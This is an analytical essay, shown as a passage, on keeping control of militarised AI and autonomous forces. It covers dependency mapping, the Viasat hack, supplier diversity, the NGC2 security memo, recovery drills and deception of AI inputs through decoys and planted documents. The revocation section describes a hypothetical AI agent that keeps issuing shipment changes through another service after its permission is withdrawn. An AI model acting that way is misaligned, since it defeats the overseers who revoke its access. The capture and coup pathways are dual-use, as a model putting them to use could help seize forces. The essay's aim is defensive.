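It helps to begin by writing down, in numbers, what must not happen. For example, an army might have 1,000 autonomous vehicles, half from each of two makers, split among ten battalions. Its engineers could decide that no single compromise may give anyone control of 300 of them.

They list every person, credential, model, update server, cloud service and supplier that can change what the vehicles do or what their operators see. Then they draw an arrow from each item to everything it can alter. For example, an administrator can alter the login server, the login server determines who can send missions, and the missions move the vehicles. An item's reach is everything the arrows lead to from it, in any number of steps. Most surprises come from the longer paths. A help desk that can reset the administrator's password also reaches all 1,000 vehicles, though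 few people would think to list it among those who control weapons.

The engineers should record separately how many vehicles each item could stop, how many it could mislead and how many it could direct, since these correspond to disruption, deception and capture. Part of the result might look like this:

| Item | Can stop | Can mislead | Can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battalion commander's login | 100 | 0 | 100 |
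| One maker's update server | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Satellite network | 1,000 | 0 | 0, if vehicles check that orders are genuine |
| Model that labels objects on the shared map | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Login server's administrator, or the help desk | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If capture is the main worry, the engineers should first split up the system with the largest entry in the last column. Five login servers, each covering 200 vehicles and with its own administrators and help desk, would bring that entry below 300. The update servers would then have the largest entries, at 500 each, so the engineers would work on those next. They would also have to redo the list whenever somebody connected a new service.

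The US Navy found one of its dependencies by accident when a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test (Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX*, 2026). Nobody captured the boats, so the outage belongs in the "can stop" column. In tests that April, Starlink had already struggled to carry enough data to control several vehicles at once.

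### The Viasat attack

An attack in 2022 showed how widely hackers can cause disruption through one management network. On 24 February, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* blamed Russia and named the Ukrainian military as the probable main target. The EU and the United States also blamed Russia.

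According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised people connect to a company's internal network from outside. They moved from there to the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems, and sent commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory so that the modems couldn't reconnect. Tens of thousands dropped off the network, including most of the active ones in Ukraine. Aerospace America reported that independent researchers in Baltimore and Spain also concluded that the attackers entered through the VPN appliance. The damage extended beyond the war, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany malfunctioned.

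The most important detail for a defender is that the attackers used legitimate management commands, which the modems carried out as designed. Viasat found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the modems' software or that the attackers had used the normal update process, so inspecting the software beforehand would probably have revealed nothing. Viasat also couldn't rely on keeping the workings of its network secret. One of its executives said the attackers had detailed knowledge of the system, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

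A dependency map could also easily have missed the affected part of the network. Viasat had bought the business from Eutelsat the year before, and a Eutelsat subsidiary was still running the ground systems under a transition agreement.

The network's internal divisions confined the damage to one consumer section, and the government customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service. But MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported that the Ukrainian military, which used Viasat for command and control, immediately suffered a significant loss of communications. Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian units were connecting through the consumer section. In that case, the internal boundary would have protected Viasat's government customers but not the Ukrainian military.

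Recovery was slow for many customers. Viasat's report explains that a factory reset would fix the damaged terminals, although the British announcement quotes the company as saying they "cannot be repaired". Over-the-air updates restored service for some customers. Viasat sent others new modems because that was quicker, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

Neither Viasat nor the British government mentions any use of AI, and the attack disrupted devices rather than capturing them. It is good evidence that one break-in can disable a fleet if a single management network can command every device. The evidence is weaker for armed vehicles, which might accept only a few kinds of remote command or require proof of who sent them. An engineer should check whether the vehicles have either safeguard.

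### How automation concentrates control

Most military units, unlike modems, have operators who might find a command strange and refuse it. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armed forces could lose this protection as they automate.

His argument starts with how orders travel. A general orders a force to take an island, and officers at each level below break that into smaller orders, until somebody steers a particular ship to a particular place. The force acts as one because each level carries out what the level above wants. But people at each level can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. They seldom do, and an army could not function if they did so often. But in the rare case where someone has corrupted the top of the chain of command, this small amount of independence stops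 the corruption from spreading automatically.

If machines replace these people and carry out every order from above, a captor has to win over or deceive fewer people. In the earlier example of an army with 1,000 vehicles, if 300 vehicles are enough and each has its own operator, the captor needs 300 people. If one person directs five vehicles, the captor needs 60 people. If a lead system directs 50 vehicles, the captor needs only six of those systems, and if one system at the top directs them all, the captor needs only that one. Torges therefore measures the risk by how few points control a decisive share of the force, and this risk rises long before machines have replaced everyone.

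He sees the process beginning in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, in which a pilot in a crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which won't hesitate as other pilots might. The next step would be a drone "mothership" that receives a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and works out by itself what each drone should do. The extreme case in his argument is a fully automated army, though he does not claim that one exists. Like Davidson and his colleagues, he expects military competition to drive the change, without anyone deciding to concentrate control.

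The weakest part of Torges's argument is probably the claim that no single hack or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries because officers and soldiers exercise some independent judgement. If officers back whichever side they expect to win, as Singh found in coups, a thousand officers who all receive the same signal can behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. Human intermediaries still provide some protection, but counting them overstates how much they provide.

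A milder version of the same problem exists in today's headquarters. Richards and Arrington describe Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and within seconds turns what it finds into options for commanders. People still choose the targets. Richards and Arrington support smaller staffs but warn that removing too much expertise and redundancy would create single points of failure.

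Nuclear forces have long had a similar problem, since a handful of people control overwhelming force. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from them:

- Integrity of command is assurance that forces act only on genuine orders from an authorised source. It relies on cryptographic proof of who sent an order, and on protecting the systems that carry it.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach. It also means avoiding a flaw that every part shares.
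- Soundness of command means checks on whether a genuine order from the top is one that should be obeyed. More than one party might have to agree before the force can act, or units might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Integrity of command and containment protect a commander against hackers and against AI systems that go wrong, so Torges thinks commanders have good reasons to want them. Soundness of command restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it first, so Torges expects resistance. Dependency mapping is mostly a tool for containment, and a simple calculation shows how much containment can achieve.

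### How much division helps

Suppose that a captor needs 300 of the 1,000 vehicles, that compromising a supplier gives the captor control of every vehicle that supplier made, and that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones, so the results can be used to compare designs but not as forecasts.

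With one supplier, the yearly risk is simply 5 percent.

With four suppliers of 250 vehicles each, the captor needs to compromise at least two. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that all four stay secure is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 percent. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 17.1 percent, where the 4 is there because it could be any of them. That leaves a chance of about 1.4 percent that two or more are compromised.

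Suppose all the vehicles also share one component, perhaps a navigation module, with its own 2 percent chance of a compromise that would give the captor all of them. The army is safe only if the component is not compromised and the captor also fails to get 300 vehicles through the suppliers. With one supplier, the chance of this is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, which leaves a risk of 6.9 percent. With four, it is 0.98 × 0.986, or about 96.6 percent, which leaves 3.4 percent. More than half of that 3.4 percent comes from the component, and adding suppliers would not reduce that part.

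The same method gives the figures for other numbers of suppliers:

| Suppliers | Vehicles from each | Captor gets 300 | The same, with the shared component | At least one supplier compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | about 333 | 14.3% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 250 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 40.1% |

Having two or three suppliers is riskier here than having one. Each still has more than 300 vehicles, which is enough for the captor, so there are more targets and capturing any one of them would suffice. Splitting the vehicles among more suppliers reduces the risk of capture only once each supplier has fewer than the captor needs. An army might still have good commercial reasons to add just a second supplier.

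Nobody knows how many vehicles a captor needs. If Davidson is right that 10 percent of an automated force could be enough, the threshold is 100 vehicles. Compromising any one of the four suppliers would then be sufficient, and the risk would be 18.5 percent instead of 1.4 percent.

The result also depends on each of the four suppliers being as secure as the single supplier. Smaller firms may have weaker security, and if each of the four had a 10 percent chance of compromise, the risk would be 5.2 percent, slightly more than with the single supplier.

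The 1.4 percent figure assumes that somebody finds and removes each compromise within the year. If compromises stay hidden, a patient captor can compromise the suppliers one at a time. After five years without any detection, the chance that at least two of the four are compromised is 22.2 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for the single supplier, so dividing the work loses nearly all its benefit. An army that uses four suppliers therefore also has to pay people to look for intruders in all of them.

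### Separate systems with shared parts

The calculation treats the suppliers as independent, but real ones often aren't. Marine Link reported that Starlink connects the Navy's uncrewed boats from two makers, BlackSea and Saronic. One Starlink outage can therefore stop both fleets. Maven and NGC2 aren't fully separate either, because both depend on Palantir.

Physically separate systems can still share a single point of failure. After Iranian strikes showed how vulnerable large data centres are, Palantir began to deploy shipping containers full of computing hardware near the front, according to TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. Spreading the hardware out is a good defence against missiles, but it does not protect against a corrupted update sent to every container.

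Base models, the general AI models that other companies build their products on, are a newer kind of shared part. A product's name may not show which base model it uses. Maven, for example, has used Claude. If another company's planning tool ran on the same model, a headquarters that used that tool to check Maven's suggestions would be relying on one model for both the suggestions and the check.

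Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this kind of uniformity "algorithmic monoculture". They worry that commands will lose the variety of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses. This would be a problem even without an attacker, because everyone would make the same mistake at the same time.

A dependency map should distinguish parts that have a common origin from parts that have a common controller. If two suppliers each keep their own copy of a model or code library, an attacker who alters one copy doesn't alter the other, but both will contain any flaw or planted behaviour that was in the original when they copied it. A shared update server or cloud account is worse, because whoever controls it can change both suppliers' products at once.

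Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform reached 1.5 million users in 2026. The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to it in August. Offering more models reduces dependence on any one of them, but if users reach them all through the same logins and servers, those remain single points of failure.

Engineers can find shared components by asking every supplier the same questions: which cloud and region the product runs on, which model and version it uses, which outside code it includes, who can approve an update, and who checks the logins. The answers need to cover at least the suppliers' own suppliers, because two companies can name different cloud services that both rely on the same login provider. The engineers can then switch off one component during an exercise and see what else stops. The Starlink outage did roughly this to the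 Navy without warning. Such a test shows what the force needs in order to work, but not who could direct it, so the engineers also have to trace the permissions.

### What division costs

Centralised systems have security advantages. Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells distributed AI to militaries, told TechRadar that centralisation gives commanders a consistent picture, plenty of computing power and a clear place to enforce security and approve models. He also thinks that it concentrates risk, a view that favours his product, but his account of centralisation's advantages is more credible because it goes against his commercial interest.

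The most obvious drawback of using several suppliers is poorer interoperability. Vehicles from four suppliers have to exchange positions, targets and orders during battle, or they may shoot at one another. The usual remedy is a common data layer like the one in NGC2, but that layer can become a single point of failure because it has access to every fleet. Its designers can reduce this danger by letting it carry messages but not change software or issue orders of its own, though someone who corrupted it could still send false information to every fleet.

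Using four products also slows patching. When researchers find a flaw in a library that all four use, four companies have to fix it, test the fix and get it approved, and attackers can study the first fix to learn how to attack the products that don't have it yet. With one supplier, the whole force gets the correction at once, but it would also get a malicious update at once. To limit that risk, many software companies release updates to a small group first and wait before releasing them to everyone else. Armies can do the same with one supplier and get some of the benefit of having several, as long as the person who releases the update can't skip the wait.

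Using four suppliers also gives attackers more targets. In the invented example, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised in a year rises from 5 percent to 18.5 percent. The army trades a small chance of losing everything for a larger chance of losing a quarter of its vehicles. That is probably a good trade if the fear is a coup, but 250 armed vehicles could still kill many people.

Units that can work alone have a similar drawback. In Scaleout's design, a device that loses its connection keeps running the last model that headquarters approved. This helps if an enemy has destroyed or taken over the data centre. But if the model itself is faulty, headquarters can't withdraw it until the connection returns.

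These drawbacks make it doubtful that commanders want containment as much as Torges believes. They deal with extra training and poorly matched equipment every day, but benefit from division only in a disaster that may never come. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, defends the Navy's use of Starlink on these grounds, telling Reuters that "you accept those vulnerabilities" in return for a service that works everywhere. He may be right about a network that can only stop the boats, but accepting vulnerabilities is much harder to justify for a server that could direct them. A force with a limited budget should therefore divide the parts that can give orders before it buys a second satellite service.

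Using several suppliers also gives little protection against a head of government, who can give orders to all four fleets without compromising any of their manufacturers.

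## Securing access, software and recovery

Dividing a force among suppliers limits what an intruder gains from one break-in, but somebody still has to keep intruders out of each part, detect those who get in, and remove them. The best public evidence of how a command system can fall short at these tasks is a memo of 5 September 2025 about the Army's NGC2 prototype. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote it, was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, responsible for judging whether the Army could accept its security risks.

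### The memo of September 2025

Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access" to it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. An intruder with a supply clerk's stolen login would therefore have seen as much as one with a general's, and a disloyal insider could have used their own login. Someone planning a coup would probably have looked first for the positions and readiness of the units most likely to resist.

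It is less clear whether such a person could have directed anything. Anduril's website described a live-fire exercise in Colorado in which soldiers used the system to fire 26 howitzer missions. If every user could open every application, they may have been able to open the one used for those missions. Nobody has said publicly whether that application had its own checks.

The system also kept no log of what users did, so investigators couldn't have found out who had opened a file that later leaked, or what an intruder had copied or changed. Insiders could have misused their access with little fear of discovery, and honest users would have had no record to clear them.

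Finally, the platform ran third-party applications that the Army had never assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 flaws that needed assessment. These counts may overstate the risk, because code scanners report many flaws that no attacker can reach and nobody had yet filtered those out, but an intruder needs only one usable flaw.

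Each weakness made the others worse. Someone who got in through a badly written application would have met no internal barriers and left no record for the Army to search.

Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli partly blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Pomerleau's fuller quotation, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, adds that the rush was further increasing the risk. Anduril had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract.

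### The replies

Anduril said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development, and that the memo was "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Palantir's statement may be true, but it doesn't answer the main findings, because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, and a platform with no vulnerabilities in its code can still show secret files to unauthorized users.

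Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army to sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". According to the headline on Collins's article, the Army resolved the risks immediately, which is a stronger claim. A mitigation can be anything from a temporary restriction on who uses an application to a complete repair.

None of these replies contradicted what Chiulli had found at the time or included evidence that an outsider could check. In the Army's defence, security reviews are meant to find such problems while a system is still a prototype, and this one produced an unusually blunt document. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress's draft defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until there was proof that the system worked.

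### What officials reported in 2026

By July 2026, when the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in California, officials were describing much tighter control. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control programmes, said every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey said security teams also kept scanning software in use. The Army had turned away vendors that couldn't meet its requirements, and Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside a year of tests.

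In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel, who described the incident to Axios, apparently didn't say what they found. The incident is good evidence that the tools can isolate an application, but without knowing whether the alarm was false, nobody can judge how well they recognise an intruder.

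If these accounts are right, the Army has addressed the finding about unassessed applications. It has probably also addressed part of the finding about logs, since tools must record behaviour to detect anything unusual. Less public information is available on whether a supply clerk can still open everything. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reported that Army leaders considered identity and access management essential to the system, which shows they had understood the problem a few weeks after the memo.

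The soldiers at Fort Irwin complained mostly about availability. Hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some troops cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Heat is also a security problem if it stops a tablet from receiving an urgent software fix.

### What independent testers have published

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) tests weapons independently of the people who buy them and reports to Congress. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for NGC2 among its Army programmes. The report covers the year to September 2025, when the prototype was very new, which could explain the omission. But DOT&E had stopped overseeing the older Command Post Computing Environment in July 2025, because the tests needed for its deployment were complete. The Army was therefore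 moving to NGC2, which had no published independent evaluation like the one for the older software.

DOT&E judged in *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* that the older system could survive cyberattack when trained Army cyber soldiers defended it with the right tools. NGC2 will presumably also need such defenders. Welch acknowledged in DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* that the next units will have less time to prepare than the test divisions had. I Corps was due to receive the first applications in September 2026.

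DOT&E's other results are a reason not to accept assurances too quickly. It found that six of the 12 military systems it assessed that year were survivable, four were not and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. In some tests, the people playing the attackers were barred from parts of the network.

Independent testers can assess a command system before its design is finished. DOT&E carried out six cyber assessments of the Joint Fires Network in one year while it was still in development. DOT&E has also begun planning field assessments of the Army's secret-level network with I Corps and the 25th Infantry Division, both of which are on the list for NGC2.

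The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Army Modernization* in August 2026. Both of its recommendations to the Army concern the schedule and cost of NGC2, but its summary of a report by the Army Test and Evaluation Command is more useful for security. The report covers an exercise in January and February 2026. The testers were positive about the software and the radio links, though the exercise hadn't stressed the links fully. Nearly five months after Chiulli's memo, they had yet to review the system's vulnerabilities or profile how well it would survive new threats, and they left both to later events.

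Officials have described sensible repairs, but no independent tester has publicly confirmed them. The Fort Irwin exercise may have supplied some evidence that they work. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and it quotes one of its leaders as saying that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than moving too fast.

### Six controls and how each one fails

Repairs to the 2025 prototype would probably begin with giving each person, device and program its own identity, because the system can't limit or record what each one does until it can identify them. The login method also has to suit the conditions. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the 4th Division's commander, said that an early NGC2 tablet made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. People tend to respond to such demands by sharing logins or leaving the device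 unlocked. Vendors changed the design so that soldiers log in once while other checks run in the background. This is probably safer overall, although anyone who picks up a lost tablet may find it open. Signs of failure include an account that is active in two places at once and a team of six in which only one person ever logs in.

Once identities are in place, the engineer can apply least privilege, which means giving each person and AI agent only the access their current job requires. An inspector can test this by borrowing a supply clerk's account and trying to open the artillery application. Unneeded access often builds up as people change jobs and keep their old permissions, so permissions that nobody has used for months are a warning sign. Strict limits can also get people killed if a captain suddenly needs a neighbouring unit's data and cannot open it. Engineers usually address this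 with emergency access that opens immediately, alerts a supervisor and soon expires. If staff use it every day, the ordinary permissions are set wrongly.

Some actions are too dangerous for anyone to complete alone, even with the right permissions. Separation of duties divides these actions between people, so that one engineer writes a software change and another releases it, or one administrator creates an account and another gives it powers. A disloyal insider then has to recruit a partner, who may report the plot. The control has failed if records show the same person doing both steps, or if approvals arrive seconds after every request. It has also failed, less visibly, if one help desk can reset both people's passwords.

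These arrangements are hard to enforce without trustworthy records, and an administrator can usually edit an ordinary log. In a tamper-evident log, the computer calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry's contents and the fingerprint before it:

*fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

*H* is a function whose result changes completely if any part of its input changes. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. An intruder could recalculate the whole chain, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an office that its administrators don't control, because a rewritten chain won't match that office's copy.

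A log can't prevent someone from switching it off. If a machine that normally produces a thousand entries an hour suddenly produces none, or if there is a gap in the entry numbers, someone needs to inspect the machine in person. Someone also has to read the entries, and planners can easily overlook that work when they buy the storage.

Signing software protects it from tampering. The maker signs each release with a secret key, and every device checks the signature and rejects a program that has been altered since. This stops an outsider from sending a corrupted update. It would not have protected Viasat's modems, which carried out valid management commands. Signing also doesn't detect flaws, so the Army could have signed the application that had 25 serious ones. If an attacker gets into the systems the maker uses to build its software, the maker will sign the malicious version itself. DOT&E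 therefore recommends cyber assessments of these "software factories" and their supply chains. Engineers can also look for devices running a version that isn't on the approved list, or rebuild a program independently from its source code and compare the result with the released version.

Even legitimate, correctly signed software becomes less safe as researchers discover new flaws in it, so the last control is continuous scanning. Ellis argued that taking the whole system apart for security scans after building it "would take forever". Scanning is good at finding known flaws but less good at finding new ones. A broken scanner is easy to miss because it produces no alerts, just like a working scanner on a clean system. One remedy is to plant a harmless test flaw every week and check whether the scanner reports it. Another is to compare the list of scanned applications with the list of those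 running.

Test results need protection too, because an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws to break in. DOT&E and the Army's test command are assessing the security of the Army's test organisation, partly by sending its staff fake phishing emails.

### Who accepts the risk

No system passes every check, so an authorising official has to decide whether each one is safe enough. The official reads the security plan, the test results and the list of known weaknesses, and weighs the remaining risk against the military need. The official can then grant an authorisation to operate, grant one with conditions and an expiry date, or refuse.

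The official needs enough technical knowledge to understand the evidence and enough independence to act on it. Chiulli worked for the chief information officer, and a separate programme office was developing NGC2 with its vendors. An official whose career depended on delivering the system on time would have found that memo much harder to write.

This is why it matters that Feinberg moved the role for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. DefenseScoop reported that his directive also covered the commercial cloud infrastructure that Maven runs on. A reasonable case for the change is that Maven has grown well beyond analyzing satellite images and that the research and engineering office has relevant expertise. The office's developmental-testing branch, DTE&A, sponsors a working group through which the services improve their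 cyber testing.

The same directive, however, told Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering, to write a plan for accelerating the Pentagon's whole network of connected command systems. The plan also had to consider a permanent home for Maven within that effort. Michael's office is now responsible both for speeding the work up and for deciding when security should slow it down, which is a separation-of-duties problem at the level of a department. This doesn't show that anyone has lowered a standard, and the previous agency also had an interest in Maven's success. The office could reduce the conflict by giving the security decision to someone the plan's managers can't promote or dismiss.

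The handover is a risk because a new official can easily inherit old approvals without rereading the evidence. The geospatial agency referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operations security. In closed session, a congressional committee could still ask when the current authorisation expires, which conditions remain unmet and who last attacked the system in a test. Repeated extensions would be a bad sign, as would an official who has never refused approval.

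In principle, the official can also withdraw an authorisation, but with so many users and a war under way, hardly anyone would dare unless commanders could manage without Maven for a while.

### Recovering from a break-in

Recovery usually starts with isolating the affected part before the problem spreads. Prepared staff can do this quickly. In July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents, stopped the test and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. An hour may be too long in battle, which is the argument for automatic quarantine like the kind the Army tested.

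But an attacker who learned what triggers an automatic quarantine could make the artillery application look suspicious and get it isolated just before an assault. Commanders therefore need a way to release an application, preferably with a second person's approval and a permanent record. They should also decide in advance which components are too important to isolate. Isolating NGC2's common data layer, for example, would affect nearly every application.

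The next step is to revoke the intruder's credentials. Closing the account may not end sessions already open or stop software agents to which the user delegated work. In Eurasia Review's hypothetical case, an officer withdraws an AI system's permission to redirect shipments and the screen confirms the withdrawal, but an agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Staff should therefore check the records of the systems that carry out the actions rather than rely on the confirmation.

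Captured tablets without a connection are harder to lock out, because they can't receive the message revoking their credentials. Designers can make credentials expire automatically. If a credential lasts eight hours, the enemy can use a captured tablet that stays offline for up to eight hours, but a loyal unit that is jammed for nine hours loses access to its own system. A shorter period gives the enemy less time but locks out jammed units sooner. Armies could reasonably choose different periods for a map and for an application that requests artillery fire.

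A coup plotter could also use revocation to cancel the credentials of every officer likely to resist, which would keep them from seeing the shared map or sending orders through the system. Cancelling many accounts at once should therefore require people from different offices. Commanders should also hold sealed emergency credentials that no single administrator can cancel.

After that, engineers can restore a known-good version, a copy of the software and data from before the break-in. They need to know when the break-in happened, which is another reason to keep reliable logs. If an intruder entered in March and the oldest backup is from April, every backup is suspect. Restoring the programs won't correct altered data. A clean map application will still display a false position if its data is wrong, so staff have to check the map against the positions units report by radio.

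While the engineers work, the unit has to keep fighting with radio and paper. Some soldiers at Fort Irwin kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets, but only because they were still learning to use them. Such habits tend to disappear as people gain confidence, unless commanders insist on practice. Units can't count on the older digital systems as a backup indefinitely, because the Army plans to replace some of them within 30 months, according to GAO.

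Smaller staffs make it harder to return to manual work. Working by hand at the old pace, the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people could do about 1 percent of what the 2003 cell did. A headquarters that loses its AI therefore can't just do the same work more slowly, so its commander has to choose beforehand which few tasks to keep, or find more people.

Manual practice, such as regular calls to neighbouring units, also helps officers notice false information on the shared map. Spoken and paper orders can also be forged, so units need a way to authenticate them.

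### What an exercise can measure

Commanders often report that an exercise went well, which is difficult to compare from one year to the next. Exercise staff could instead have a friendly team break in and record the following:

| Measure | How to record it | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the intruder's first action to a defender's first report | The intruder has to announce the attack |
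| Time to isolate | From that report until the affected part can reach nothing else | Staff argue about who may disconnect it |
| Time to revoke | From the decision until the last device, session and agent rejects the credential | The screen confirms it while some devices still accept it |
| Completeness of the logs | Share of the intruder's actions that investigators can reconstruct | Actions appear under a shared account, or not at all |
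| False quarantines | Healthy applications cut off, and the time needed to release them | Crews turn off the monitoring |
| Time to restore | From isolation until clean software runs with data that units have confirmed | Nobody knows which backup is clean |
| Tasks possible without the AI | Out of 20 essential tasks, how many the staff finish in time with the AI off, and then with the whole platform off | Only one or two older officers know how |

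A unit's essential tasks might include finding its own troops, requesting artillery, warning aircraft out of the line of fire and evacuating the wounded. Trying these tasks with only the AI switched off, and then with everything switched off, shows how much the unit depends on the model and how much it depends on the network.

The average time devices take to reject a stolen credential can mislead, as Eurasia Review also warns. Suppose 990 of a force's 1,000 devices reject the credential within two minutes, while the other ten take nine hours. The average is about seven and a half minutes, but an intruder holding one of those ten devices has nine hours to use it. The exercise report should give the slowest time as well as the average.

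A small number of trials can also make defenders look better than they are. A staff that detects only 74 percent of intrusions would still catch all ten in a test exercise about one time in twenty. Repeating the test over several exercises would give a more precise estimate of the staff's true detection rate.

A rise in reported incidents can be a good sign. DOT&E found that Navy ships reported more incidents during simulated attacks once they had an embedded cyber defence team and prepared responses, and it counted this as an improvement. Some exercises should also begin with a test of physical security. DOT&E's teams ran such tests at military sites in nine missions that year, and at several sites they found weaknesses that allowed a later cyber break-in.

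The attackers and defenders in a test can work together, which DOT&E calls purple teaming. The attackers report each weakness as they find it, and the defenders repair it almost at once. This improves a system quickly, but it is a poor test of how fast the defenders detect intruders, because they know that an attack is coming. A realistic measurement requires an attack they don't expect, and DOT&E now runs some campaigns in which its teams stay inside military networks for long periods, as a patient enemy would.

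## Protecting the information the AI reads in use

A command system can do well in such an exercise and still mislead its commander, because the AI in it reads material that comes from outside. Cameras film whatever is in front of them, including things an enemy has put there. Reports can be false, and a document can contain text that somebody wrote for an AI to find. An attacker who uses these openings doesn't have to break into the network or change the model. (Data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from, leaves its effects in the model itself and needs different checks.)

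### Deceived sensors

Suppose an enemy builds a fake missile launcher out of wood and sheet metal and parks it in the desert. A drone films it, a vision model labels it "launcher", and an analyst with hundreds of other labels to check accepts this one. The decoy becomes a target nomination with a suggested weapon. The commander sees it on a map, marked with the same symbol as a real launcher, and wastes a missile on it or, if the enemy chose the spot carefully, hits whatever stands next to it.

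The best time to catch a decoy mislabelled as a launcher is before the label becomes a target nomination, because people at later stages mostly work with the symbol and have less evidence to check. If the system also uses radar or a heat sensor, the decoy's builder has to imitate another property. Older imagery may show that the supposed launcher has never moved. The analyst can also re-examine the original picture if the system keeps it easy to open.

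Since a shared model repeats its mistakes everywhere, a decoy that works once may work along the whole front until somebody notices.

Hiding a real launcher from the AI is probably harder than building a fake one. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to make the Pentagon's AI miss objects. They found many of them infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and had no practical way to deliver the attack. This is somewhat reassuring about cameras but much less so about documents, which an attacker can often deliver just by publishing them.

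### False and altered reports

Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so militaries have a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public information. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that this leaves the systems more exposed to forged documents and synthetic images, which AI can produce in bulk.

If someone publishes a false story, the system might retrieve it while answering an officer's question, and the model might repeat it in a summary. The officer might have distrusted the original website, but in the summary the false claim looks just like the sentence before it, which was based on satellite data.

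NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 consumer chatbots on false claims spreading online that June. In 330 tests, the chatbots gave false information 94 times, refuted the claim 198 times and gave no response 38 times. The false claim they repeated most widely was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. This story got into their answers without anyone having to hack a system. These were public chatbots tested more than a year ago, and current models may well do better.

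An intruder or insider could also alter a genuine report after a unit sends it. If "bridge intact" becomes "bridge destroyed", a planning tool will route the convoy another way, perhaps into an ambush. A cryptographic signature on the original report would reveal the change, as would a radio call to the unit. A signature can't help if the unit itself was wrong or lying.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

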